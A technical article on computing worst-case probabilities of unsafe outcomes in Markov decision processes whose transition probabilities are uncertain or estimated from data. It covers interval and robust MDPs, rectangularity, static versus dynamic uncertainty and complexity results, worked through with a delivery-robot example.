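# Probabilistic safety guarantees when transition probabilities are uncertain or learned

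## Markov models, unsafe outcomes and the two kinds of uncertainty

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that a system which behaves partly at random will reach an unsafe condition with at most some stated probability. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a requirement that the probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds be at most one in a million. Engineers can check such a requirement with probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification. They build a mathematical model of the system, assign a probability to every step, or transition, it can take, and calculate the probability of the bad outcome. Although the calculation is exact or nearly so, the transition probabilities usually are not, because they are estimated from test runs or taken from a model that a learning algorithm fitted to data. Researchers study how much of the guarantee still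 holds in that case, and how to calculate a bound that holds even if the transition probabilities are somewhat wrong.

### Chains, decisions and policies

The simplest model of this kind is the Markov chain. It consists of a set of states $S$, an initial state, and, for every pair of states, a probability $P(s,s')$ that a system in $s$ moves to $s'$ at its next step. For each $s$, these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of each step depends only on the present state, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

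Suppose that at each step, a delivery robot under way either crashes, finishes its delivery or keeps driving. Its engineers have watched 1,000 of these steps and counted 10 crashes, 190 finishes and 800 continuations. Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives a Markov chain in which the robot crashes with probability 0.01 per step, finishes with probability 0.19 and continues with probability 0.80. Once the robot has crashed or finished, it stays in that state.

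Most systems leave something open besides chance: a controller picks a speed, or other traffic does something that nobody can put a probability on. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents this by adding actions. In each state $s$ some action $a$ comes first, and chance then draws the next state from a distribution $P(s,a,\cdot)$ that belongs to that state and action. The function $P$ that holds all these distributions is the transition function. A policy is a rule that chooses the actions. It may look at the whole history so far and may itself choose at random; a memoryless policy looks only at the current state. Once somebody has fixed the policy, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. (Verification papers also call a policy a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary. The last name is unlucky, since work on uncertain probabilities uses "adversary" for an imagined opponent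 who sets the probabilities.)

In an MDP, the probability of an unsafe outcome can depend heavily on the policy. The tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a small example in which a system has two procedures for executing a task. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure. The probability of reaching the failure state is therefore 0 under a policy that always picks the safe procedure and 0.5 under one that always picks the risky procedure. The tutorial also describes a policy that picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and the safe one on every later attempt. This policy has to remember whether it has tried before, and it reaches the failure state with probability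 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Now mark some states as unsafe and call the set of them $U$. The unsafe probability is the probability that a run ever enters $U$ or, with a bounded horizon, that it does so within a stated number of steps. The requirement reads

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi,P}(\text{the run enters } U)\;\le\; p ,$$

where the superscripts record that the left side depends on the policy $\pi$ and on the transition function $P$. If an unknown environment makes the choices, the requirement has to hold for the policy with the highest unsafe probability, which is 0.5 in the task example. A designer who is free to choose looks for the lowest, which is 0. The horizon matters as well. A machine that runs forever with the same small chance of crashing at every step will crash eventually with probability 1, so for such a machine only a bounded requirement makes sense.

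### Calculating the unsafe probability

The standard method is value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the run. Let $x_k(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of entering $U$ within $k$ steps from state $s$. With no steps left, $x_0$ is 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. After that, unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

$$x_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_k(s').$$

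In the formula, the first step leads to $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, and $k$ steps remain from there. A designer who wants the safest policy replaces the maximum with a minimum. A Markov chain has no choice of actions, so it needs neither. After $H$ rounds, the values are exact for a horizon of $H$ steps. If the number of steps is unbounded, the values increase towards a limit, which is the smallest solution of the equation with the same $x$ on both sides. We have to specify the smallest solution because the equation for the robot's finished state is $x=x$, which every number solves, although the correct value is 0.

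For the robot under way the rule becomes $x_{k+1}=0.01+0.8\,x_k$. It produces 1%, 1.8%, 2.44%, 2.95% and 3.36% for horizons of one to five steps, so a requirement of "at most 3%" holds over four steps and fails over five. The limit solves $x=0.01+0.8x$, which gives

$$x=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.19}=5\%.$$

Because the values approach the limit from below, stopping early underestimates the risk, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety claim. After ten rounds the robot's figure is still 4.5%. In a large model where probability moves slowly, the values can seem to have settled while they are still far from the limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), lists several remedies, including interval iteration, which computes a second sequence that approaches the limit from above and stops when the two sequences are close enough.

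### What the 5% is worth

The 5% correctly summarizes the data, since 200 of the 1,000 steps ended a trip and ten of those trips ended in a crash, but it is a weak guarantee. If the true crash probability per step were 0.015 and the probability of finishing were still 0.19, the eventual risk would be 0.015/0.205, or 7.3%. Such a robot would still crash ten times or fewer in 1,000 steps about 12% of the time. The estimate just meets a requirement of "at most 5%", but an estimate made this way is about as likely to fall below the true risk as above it.

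Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that the usual practice was to ignore statistical errors and compute the best policy as though the estimated probabilities were true, even though that policy can be quite sensitive to small changes in them. Larger models make this problem worse than the robot example suggests. Suilen and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate along a path. The value of a policy also depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so Grand-Clément (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may not do well under others close by. In addition, a designer who compares many policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to choose one whose risk has been underestimated.

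### Randomness in the system and ignorance about it

The robot's next trip involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the process itself, which the transition probabilities of an MDP describe. Because of it, even someone who knew all three probabilities exactly could not predict whether the trip will end in a crash. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce, and it arises here because nobody knows the probabilities exactly. Observing another 10,000 steps would narrow the range of plausible crash rates without making the robot crash any less often.

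Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with a car. If the same force is applied to the car many times, it reaches slightly different speeds because of effects too complicated to track, and a probability distribution describes this variation well. The car's mass, by contrast, has one value, which is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. With no information on which values are likelier, Badings and colleagues see no logical reason to treat the mass as random. A range states what is known without assuming more. If likelihoods are available, a Bayesian can put a distribution on the mass.

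Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) notes that a coin flip is most naturally aleatoric, but involves both kinds if the coin's bias is unknown. Likewise, an MDP with estimated transition probabilities has aleatoric uncertainty about which transition will occur and epistemic uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

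Suilen and colleagues stress that treating a range of probabilities as an expression of ignorance is an extra assumption. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.005 per step on dry days and 0.015 on wet ones, and the model has no state for the weather. The range from 0.005 to 0.015 then reflects real variation at the site, and a million further steps would not shrink it. They would give a very precise average over days, but that average would understate the risk on every wet day. Simplifying a model can have a similar effect. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) proposed ranges for models in which several detailed states have been merged into one, where the range covers the differences among the merged states. The worst-case mathematics is the same under either reading, but more testing can narrow the range only if it expresses ignorance.

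### From data to a bound

The common way to handle all this is to replace the single transition function by an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, the set of transition functions considered possible. An MDP with an uncertainty set is a robust MDP. Its worst-case unsafe probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\overline r(\pi)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi,P}(\text{the run enters } U),$$

and a designer looks for the policy that makes $\overline r(\pi)$ as small as possible. The literature pictures this as a game against "nature", an imagined adversary who picks the probabilities from $\mathcal P$ to do the most harm.

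In the most common kind of robust MDP, the interval MDP (IMDP), each transition probability has its own lower and upper bound. The uncertainty set contains every transition function that respects these bounds and whose probabilities out of each state and action add up to 1. The second condition can rule out values that the bounds allow. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability must be at least 0.6, even though its lower bound is 0.5, because the second can be at most 0.4.

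Suppose the robot's crash probability is between 0.005 and 0.02, its finish probability between 0.16 and 0.22, and its continuation probability between 0.77 and 0.83. The eventual risk of a crash is highest when the crash probability is 0.02 and the finish probability is 0.16. The continuation probability is then 0.82, which is within its bounds, and the risk is 0.02/0.18, or 11.1%. The risk is lowest when the crash probability is 0.005 and the finish probability is 0.22, which gives 0.005/0.225, or 2.2%. The point estimate easily met a requirement of at most 10%, but these ranges don't guarantee that the robot meets it.

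With the set in place, the route from observations to a guarantee is short. Statistical inequalities turn the counts into intervals wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random data, the set contains the true transition function $P_0$. An algorithm computes the worst case over the set. The result is an upper bound on the unsafe probability, and it inherits the confidence level $1-\delta$ of the set:

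$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\big(r(\pi,P_0)\le \overline r(\pi)\big)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}(P_0\in\mathcal P)\;\ge\;1-\delta ,$$

where $r(\pi,P_0)$ is the true unsafe probability. Grand-Clément sets the equivalent statement for rewards as an exercise, and the proof takes one line: whenever $P_0$ lies in the set, its risk is among those over which the supremum runs. Nothing in the argument depends on how anyone chose the policy. It covers a policy picked with the help of the same data, and so the selection effect that spoils point estimates does no damage here.

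The first inequality can be far from tight, because the upper bound on the risk may hold even when the set does not contain the true probabilities. This can happen, for example, when the robot's true crash probability lies below the bottom of its interval. Bounds of this kind therefore tend to be cautious, and sometimes very cautious.

The statement "with 95% confidence, at most 11.1% of trips end in a crash" contains two different probabilities. The 11.1% is an upper bound on the fraction of trips that end in a crash. The 95% describes the procedure used to calculate that bound. If many teams each watched a fresh 1,000 steps and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. Both numbers depend on the assumption that the same fixed $P_0$ produced the data and governs the robot in use, so a bound calculated from 1,000 steps in dry weather comes with no such guarantee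 in rain.

### Where the models came from

The problem is nearly as old as MDPs themselves. Silver (1963) studied it in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it both as a game against the worst case and in Bayesian form. Computer scientists developed a similar model for a different purpose. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities, the idea behind what are now called interval Markov chains. They used these sets to define which processes were acceptable implementations of a specification, rather than to represent uncertainty about a process's true probabilities.

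Givan and colleagues brought intervals on transition probabilities and rewards into artificial intelligence with bounded-parameter MDPs, which are essentially what are now called interval MDPs. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents them as an efficiently solvable special case of the already known MDPs with imprecise parameters. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the methods to the probability of reaching a given set of states, which is how the probability of an unsafe outcome is expressed.

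The robust MDP in its present form dates from two 2005 papers: Iyengar (2005), the published version of Iyengar's report, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Satia and Lave and several successors had taken the set of transition probabilities as given, and Iyengar complained that none of them discussed how to construct it. The new papers built the set from statistical confidence or likelihood regions, and Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that for suitable regions the worst-case calculation takes hardly more work than the ordinary one. In the report, Iyengar credited them with obtaining those computational results first. He also objected that an earlier version of their work had not justified the backward calculation, which gives the true worst case only if nature's choice at one state and time does not restrict its later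 choices. Iyengar called this condition rectangularity and conceded that it is not always appropriate.

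## What nature may choose: dependence between transitions and change over time

The worst case over an uncertainty set depends on two further assumptions. The first is whether nature's choice for one transition limits its choice for another, which is the issue Iyengar's rectangularity addresses. The second is whether nature must keep its choice for the whole run or can change it at every step. Different assumptions can lead to very different risks, even when the probability ranges are the same.

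### One unknown quantity in two places

Suppose a system can fail only by passing through two states. From the first it moves on to the second with probability $x$ and otherwise stops safely. From the second it fails with probability $1-x$ and otherwise stops safely. Its engineers know only that $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the same $x$ governs both states, the probability of failure is $x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x=0.5$. If nature may pick a separate value for each state, it picks 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second:

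$$\max_{x}\;x(1-x)=0.25,\qquad \max_{x_1,x_2}\;x_1(1-x_2)=0.9\times 0.9=0.81 .$$

The gap widens as the path gets longer. If the system must pass through three such pairs of states before it fails, the worst-case probability of failure is 1.6% with one shared $x$ and 53% with six independent values.

Ordinary backward calculation gives a risk of 0.81, which is too high because the calculation lets $x$ differ between the two states. It starts at the second state, where the worst $x$ is 0.1 and the risk is 0.9, and carries only that 0.9 back to the first state, where the worst $x$ is 0.9. Checking only the ends of the range underestimates the risk. Both $x=0.1$ and $x=0.9$ give 0.09, far below the true worst case for a shared $x$, which occurs in the middle of the range.

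An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature can choose the distribution for each state-action pair independently, so that $\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{s,a}$. It is s-rectangular if the choices in different states are independent but the actions within one state may share an unknown, so that $\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s}$. A set that links the choices in different states is non-rectangular. The name comes from geometry, because independent values $(x_1,x_2)$ fill a square, while a shared $x$ allows only the points on its diagonal. "Rectangular" alone usually means (s,a)-rectangular. Every interval MDP is (s,a)-rectangular, because the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 applies to each state-action pair separately.

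Suilen and colleagues show all three cases in one small model. Action $a$ leads from state 0 to state 1 with probability $p$, action $b$ does so with probability $q$, and $r is a transition probability in state 2. If each can take any value between 0.1 and 0.9 independently of the others, the set of transition functions is (s,a)-rectangular. Requiring $q=2p$ links two actions in the same state, so the set is only s-rectangular. Adding $r=p$ links two states and makes the set non-rectangular. By Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular if combining any two of its transition functions, using one for some states and the other for the rest, always gives a function in the set.

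Links between states are common in practice, since one worn motor or one spell of bad weather affects many transitions at once. Parker, Lacerda and Hawes, in course slides on the website of the model checker PRISM, give the example of a vessel that must reach a goal through water with an unknown current. Under rectangularity, nature can pick the most damaging current separately for every position and heading, although in each scenario considered a single current acts on the whole area.

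An engineer who cannot solve the linked problem can replace $\mathcal P$ with what Grand-Clément calls its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The extension allows every combination of the distributions that members of $\mathcal P$ assign to each state-action pair. The extension of the diagonal, for example, is the whole square. Because the extension contains $\mathcal P$, its worst case is at least as high, so a bound computed from it stays valid at the same confidence level. The bound may be very loose, as with 0.81 in place of 0.25. Methods that keep the link need more computation.

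### Whether nature sees the action

With an s-rectangular set, the worst case also depends on whether nature knows which action the policy has just taken. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, action $a$ earns 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, while action $b$ earns 100 with probability $x$ and 50 otherwise. Both actions share the same $x$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it sets $x=0.9$ after $a$ and $x=0.1$ after $b$, so the expected payoff is $0.9\times 50+0.1\times 100=55$ for either action. If nature does not see the action, its best choice is $x=0.5$, and the expected payoff is 75.

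A policy guarantees the 75 by tossing a fair coin between the two actions, since this gives 75 for every $x$. A policy that always takes $a$ guarantees only 55, because nature knows the policy even when it cannot see the individual action. If the payoff of 50 represents a crash, the coin lowers the worst-case crash probability from 0.9 to 0.5. The coin gives this protection if $x$ is a fixed property of a machine, but not if whatever determines $x$ reacts to the action. Suilen and colleagues remark that work on s-rectangular models often leaves implicit the assumption that nature cannot see the action, so anyone who relies on such a bound has to check whether that assumption holds.

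### Fixed once or chosen afresh

Under static uncertainty, nature picks one transition function from $\mathcal P$ before the run and keeps it. Under dynamic uncertainty, it may pick a new one from the same set at every step. Since it may also pick the same function every time, the dynamic worst case is at least as bad as the static one.

"Dynamic" is still ambiguous, because it matters what nature has seen when it sets the probabilities for the current step. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases. In all three, nature knows the earlier states and actions.

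| What nature has seen of the present step | Links that still constrain it | Worst case for a memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| The state and the action | None | Equals the static worst case over the (s,a)-rectangular extension |
| The state only | Between actions in that state | Equals the static worst case over the s-rectangular extension |
| Neither | Between all transitions at that step | Can exceed the static worst case over $\mathcal P$ if $\mathcal P$ is non-rectangular |

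If $\mathcal P$ is already (s,a)-rectangular, the three cases coincide. If $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular, it makes no difference whether nature sees the state.

Nature can sometimes cause a higher risk if it sees the current state before choosing $x$, as a one-step example shows. A run starts in one of two states with equal probability, and its next step is unsafe with probability $x$ from one and $1-x$ from the other, with the same range for $x$ as before. If nature chooses after seeing the state, the risk is 0.9. If it chooses before, the risk is $0.5x+0.5(1-x)=0.5$ for every $x$. In the earlier example, the run visits one state after the other, so nature doesn't need to see the state. It can choose $x=0.9$ at the first step and $x=0.1$ at the second, and the risk is still 0.81. A link between states that a run visits at different times therefore constrains only a static nature.

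When nature has to choose before it sees the state, it must rely on a belief about where the system is, so Grand-Clément treats nature's problem as partially observable. The controller may then need more than a memoryless policy. In one example in the notes, the best memoryless policy guarantees a reward of 3/10, while a policy that changes its action probabilities after the first step guarantees 5/16. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies robust models by whether the controller and the adversary may each use the whole history, the current state and time, or the current state alone.

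### Why the freedom to change is often worth nothing

For a rectangular set and an unlimited number of steps, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst case for every memoryless policy. Iyengar proved a result of this kind for rewards, and the same holds for the probability of reaching a set of states in an interval model. The worst cases agree because fixing a memoryless policy $\pi$ leaves nature with an MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,a)$ and whose actions at $(s,a)$ are the distributions in $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. If nature picks the distribution $p$, the next pair is $(s',a')$ with probability $p(s')\,\pi(s',a')$. Nature's objective is to maximize the probability of entering $U$.

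In an ordinary finite MDP with such a goal, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal. With interval bounds, nature has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but it needs only the finitely many at the corners of each set. Nature can therefore play optimally by fixing one distribution for each pair and using it at every visit. Rectangularity guarantees that these distributions together form a member of $\mathcal P$, which a static nature could have picked at the start. This last step fails in the shared-$x$ example, because nature's best choice is 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and no single $x$ gives both.

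According to other slides from the PRISM course, the best guaranteed probability of reaching a goal in a rectangular model is also the same whether the controller, nature, both or neither may use memory.

### Deadlines and policies that learn

Even when the set is rectangular, the two readings can give different results if there is a deadline, because the most harmful distribution may depend on how much time is left. Suppose a machine keeps running with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise develops either a brake fault or a leak. A brake fault leads to a crash at the next step with probability 0.5 and to a safe stop otherwise. A leak always leads to a crash two steps later. The share $\ell$ of faults that are leaks is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 1.

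If the risk is the probability of a crash within three steps, a leak is the worse fault at the first step. At the second step a brake fault is worse, because a leak would cause a crash only after the deadline. A dynamic nature therefore chooses leaks first and brake faults second, for a risk of $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5\times 0.5=0.625$. A static nature must keep one value of $\ell$, so its risk is $0.375+0.125\,\ell$, which is at most 0.5. Without the deadline, the worst-case risk is 1 under both readings.

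The delivery robot has no such reversal, because at every horizon a crash is the worst outcome and finishing is at least as good as continuing. Nature therefore gains nothing by changing its probabilities over time, and the two readings agree for any deadline. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) shows that for discounted costs, where each later step counts for less by a constant factor, the gap between the two optimal values shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. The result doesn't cover the probability of failing before a deadline, which has no discount factor.

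Under static uncertainty, a policy can also learn what nature has chosen. In an example of Grand-Clément's, one of two actions leads to a good state, which earns 1, and the other to a bad state, which earns nothing. The system then returns to the start. Nature decides once which action is the good one, and the best memoryless policy picks between them with equal probability in every round. A policy with memory does this only in the first round, observes the result and picks the good action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the memoryless policy guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37 and the learning policy 4.29. If nature may swap the actions between rounds, the policy can't use the first result to predict the next one, and the best guarantee drops to 2.37.

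The example depends on nature having only two options. If nature can instead choose any probability $p$ that the first action leads to the good state, with probability $1-p$ for the second action, it picks $p=0.5$. Both actions are then equally good, so the policy has nothing to learn, and even a static nature limits the policy to 2.37. Learning of this kind is also limited in safety problems, because an observation helps only if the system survives making it.

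### Which policies suffice and how hard the calculation is

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, classified uncertainty sets for static uncertainty and discounted rewards. Their classification, which Suilen and colleagues reproduce, shows which policies are enough to reach the optimum and how hard it is to compute a given policy's worst case. A set is convex if every average of two of its members also belongs to it.

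| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Computing a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s,a)-rectangular | Memoryless, no randomization | Polynomial time |
| Convex, s-rectangular | Memoryless, randomized | Polynomial time |
| Convex, non-rectangular | With memory, randomized | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, (s,a)-rectangular | Memoryless, no randomization | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, s-rectangular | With memory, randomized | NP-hard |
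| Non-convex, non-rectangular | With memory, randomized | NP-hard |

The payoffs of 55 and 75 show why s-rectangular sets require randomization, and the two-option example shows why non-convex s-rectangular sets require memory. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-hard problems. For non-convex (s,a)-rectangular sets, the hard part is searching an arbitrary set for its worst distribution. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that if the set is just a list of $K$ distributions for each state-action pair, the robust calculation takes only about $K$ times as much computation as the ordinary one.

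Links between states make the problem hard even when there are no actions to choose. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Goh and coauthors that starts from a network of points and one-way roads. Nature picks the transition probabilities along the roads, but the probabilities into each point must also add up to 1, which links the transitions out of different points. The system earns a reward whenever it is at the starting point, so nature tries to keep it away. Under this condition, the average number of steps between returns can't exceed the number of points, and nature achieves the lowest reward this limit allows only if every return takes exactly that many steps. That requires a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore also determine whether such a trip exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

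The polynomial entries in the table also need some care. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) explains that earlier results of this kind concerned approximate answers with the precision and the discount factor held constant. For (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, the paper proves that the exact worst case of a memoryless policy can be computed in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy meets a given threshold is in NP, meaning that a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For s-rectangular sets, the paper places the same decision in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact answers can be irrational even in tiny models with rational inputs. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which the best policy takes an action with probability $\sqrt3-1$.

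In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) investigated which structural assumptions allow some links between transitions while keeping the calculation easy. Grand-Clément later concluded in notes that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees both memoryless optimal policies and backward calculation.

### A finite list of environments

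In a multi-environment MDP, the uncertainty set is a finite list of transition functions over the same states and actions. Nature picks one environment at the start and the run stays in it, so the uncertainty is static. In general, the set is neither convex nor rectangular.

Suppose a robot's steering is wired either normally or in reverse, and the robot will have to turn away from a ledge. Under a policy without memory, the robot can only guess which way to steer, so the worst-case risk is at least 0.5. If the robot first makes a test turn in open space and remembers the result, the risk is 0. The rectangular extension also allows steering that is normal in open space and reversed at the ledge, which makes the test useless. The calculated risk returns to 0.5, or to 1 if nature sees the action.

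The PRISM slides treat the vessel this way, with five environments consisting of still water and a current from each of four directions. Among the several routes they compare, one has an expected cost between 4.31 and 6.25 in four of the environments but 14.05 in the fifth. Another has an expected cost between 9.4 and 13. The worst-case criterion selects the second route, although its expected cost is higher in four of the five environments. A policy that adapts has more options than either route, since a vessel that detects a current pushing it north can pass west of the high-cost shallows.

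Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with two environments. One general approach merges all the environments into a single partially observable model, in which the agent cannot see which environment it is in. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number of environments, while the corresponding problem for partially observable models in general is EXPTIME-complete, which is widely believed to be harder.

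### Matching the assumption to the system

Static uncertainty suits a machine whose properties are unknown but constant. Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred it because it is much easier to build an accurate confidence set for a process that does not change, but they found that the resulting game seemed hard to solve. They therefore built the set assuming fixed probabilities, then solved the dynamic problem to get an upper bound on the static one. This bound is always valid for a fixed machine, and it is exact when the set is rectangular and there is no deadline.

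Assuming static uncertainty when the probabilities can change is unsafe. If rain can start during a trip, a policy that relies on a test of the road surface at the beginning may meet a static requirement and still be dangerous. Dynamic uncertainty covers a change in weather only if $\mathcal P$ contains the probabilities for both dry and wet roads. If the data pool dry and wet days, as they did for the robot whose model had no state for the weather, the interval may be narrow and contain neither crash rate. Letting the probability vary within that interval at every step does not fix the omission. Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledged that estimating a meaningful set for probabilities that vary over time is difficult.

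Many systems lie between the two extremes. The PRISM slides describe dynamic uncertainty as often, though not always, unrealistic, depending on the time scales involved. For example, a current that turns over several hours is practically fixed during a ten-minute crossing. Using the dynamic reading there is cautious, but it can lead to the wrong policy as well as a loose bound. In an example from the slides, a system should reach its goal in exactly two steps. Taking action $b$ twice succeeds with probability 0.2. Taking action $a$ twice succeeds with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A dynamic nature can reduce this to $0.4\times 0.4=0.16$, so $b$ has the better guarantee under the dynamic reading. If the probability is in fact the same at both steps, $a$ is the better choice because it guarantees $0.4\times 0.6=0.24$.

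## Computing the worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome

For a rectangular uncertainty set, ordinary value iteration needs one addition to produce the worst case: in every round, nature picks the most harmful distribution available at each state-action pair. Let $x_k(s)$ now be the lowest probability of entering $U$ within $k$ steps from $s$ that some policy can guarantee against nature. The values in round 0 and in the unsafe states are as before, and every other state gets

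$$x_{k+1}(s)=\min_{a}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,x_k(s').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation for the unsafe probability, and applying it repeatedly is called robust value iteration. The designer chooses actions to minimize this probability, while nature chooses distributions to maximize it. If an unknown environment also chooses the actions, the minimum over actions becomes a maximum.

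### Why nature can choose one pair at a time

Suppose the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with $k$ steps to go after this one. If nature picks the distribution $p$, the risk is $\sum_{s'}p(s')\,r(s')$, where $r(s')$ is the risk from $s'$ onwards and depends on nature's later choices. Since no $p(s')$ is negative, raising any $r(s')$ never lowers the sum, so nature should make every $r(s')$ as high as possible. Against the best policy that maximum is $x_k(s')$, and nature can hold these values fixed when choosing the worst $p$.

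The argument assumes that nature can maximize all the later risks at once and still choose any $p$ in $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. Rectangularity guarantees this. The assumption fails when two states share the unknown $x$, which is why the backward calculation overstated the risk in that example.

### The sorting algorithm for intervals

The maximum over $p$ is a small optimization problem that the computer has to solve for every state-action pair in every round. For intervals, a short procedure solves it exactly:

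1. Sort the possible next states by their current value $x_k$, highest first.
2. Give every next state its lower bound. The probability still missing from a total of 1 is the budget.
3. Go down the sorted list and raise each probability to its upper bound, paying for the increase out of the budget.
4. When the budget no longer covers a full increase, give that state whatever is left. All later states keep their lower bounds.

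The result is optimal because any other allowed distribution has some probability that could be moved to a state with a higher value without lowering the risk.

The delivery robot needs wider intervals than the illustrative ones used so far. Applying a standard statistical inequality to its 1,000 observed steps gives a margin of 0.049 on either side of each estimate. The lower bound on the crash probability would then be negative, so the engineers set it to 0.001, which keeps a crash possible in every allowed model.

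| Next state | Lower bound | Upper bound | Current value | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1 | 0.059 |
| Under way | 0.751 | 0.849 | Between 0 and 1 | 0.800 |
| Finished | 0.141 | 0.239 | 0 | 0.141 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.893, which leaves a budget of 0.107. Raising the crash probability to its upper bound costs 0.058. The remaining 0.049 goes to the state "under way", which could have taken 0.098, and nothing is left for "finished". The rule for the robot becomes $x_{k+1}=0.059+0.8\,x_k$, which gives 0.059, 0.106 and 0.144 for horizons of one, two and three steps. The limit is

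$$x=\frac{0.059}{0.059+0.141}=0.295 .$$

The estimated risk was 5%, so the guarantee that 1,000 steps can support is almost six times as high.

For the robot, the order of the next states never changes. In larger models the order can change during the calculation, so the computer must sort again in each round. Sorting is still much faster than searching through the corners of the set. Haddad and Monmege (2016) explain in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that corners are distributions in which all probabilities but at most one are at a bound. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states, $n$, while the sorting procedure takes time proportional to $n\log n$.

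Other sets have similar shortcuts. An $L_1$ set contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most some distance $d$. Nature then moves $d/2$ of the probability to the worst next state, taking it from the best ones first. With $d=0.098$ the robot's worst distribution is again 0.059, 0.800 and 0.141. The two sets agree here because there are only three outcomes. With more outcomes, separate margins of 0.049 would let nature move more probability in total. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that finding the worst distribution takes polynomial time for any set described by linear inequalities and for balls around an estimate in several other norms.

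### An action with no recorded crashes

Suppose the robot also has a slow gear. In a test of similar length, it never crashed in that gear. It finished on 10% of the steps and continued on the other 90%. With margins of 0.05 and the same floor, the crash probability lies in [0.001, 0.05], the continuation probability in [0.85, 0.95] and the finish probability in [0.05, 0.15]. A designer who trusted the estimates would choose the slow gear because its estimated risk is 0.

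The sorting algorithm picks 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so the worst-case risk of always using the slow gear is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The robust policy therefore uses the normal gear, whose worst-case risk is 29.5%. The slow gear has a lower maximum crash probability per step (0.05 against 0.059), but in the worst model its trips last ten steps on average, compared with five in the normal gear, and each extra step is another chance to crash. The slow gear is rejected more because the data are limited than because there is evidence of danger. If further tests gave the same frequencies with margins of 0.01, its worst-case risk would drop to 0.01/0.10, or 10%, and the robust policy would use the slow gear instead.

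A deadline can also reverse it. The slow gear has the lower worst case when $0.05+0.9x<0.059+0.8x$, or $x<0.09$, where $x$ is the risk from still being under way after the current step. With one step left after the current one, $x$ is 0.05, and with two left it is 0.095. The best policy for a three-step horizon therefore starts in the normal gear and uses the slow gear for the last two steps. So a policy for a bounded horizon may have to depend on the time left as well as the state.

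### The best case

Reversing the sort order gives the optimistic bound, the lowest risk under any allowed model. In the normal gear, the probabilities become 0.001, 0.760 and 0.239, for a risk of 0.001/0.240, or 0.4%. That figure comes almost entirely from the floor that the engineers set by hand.

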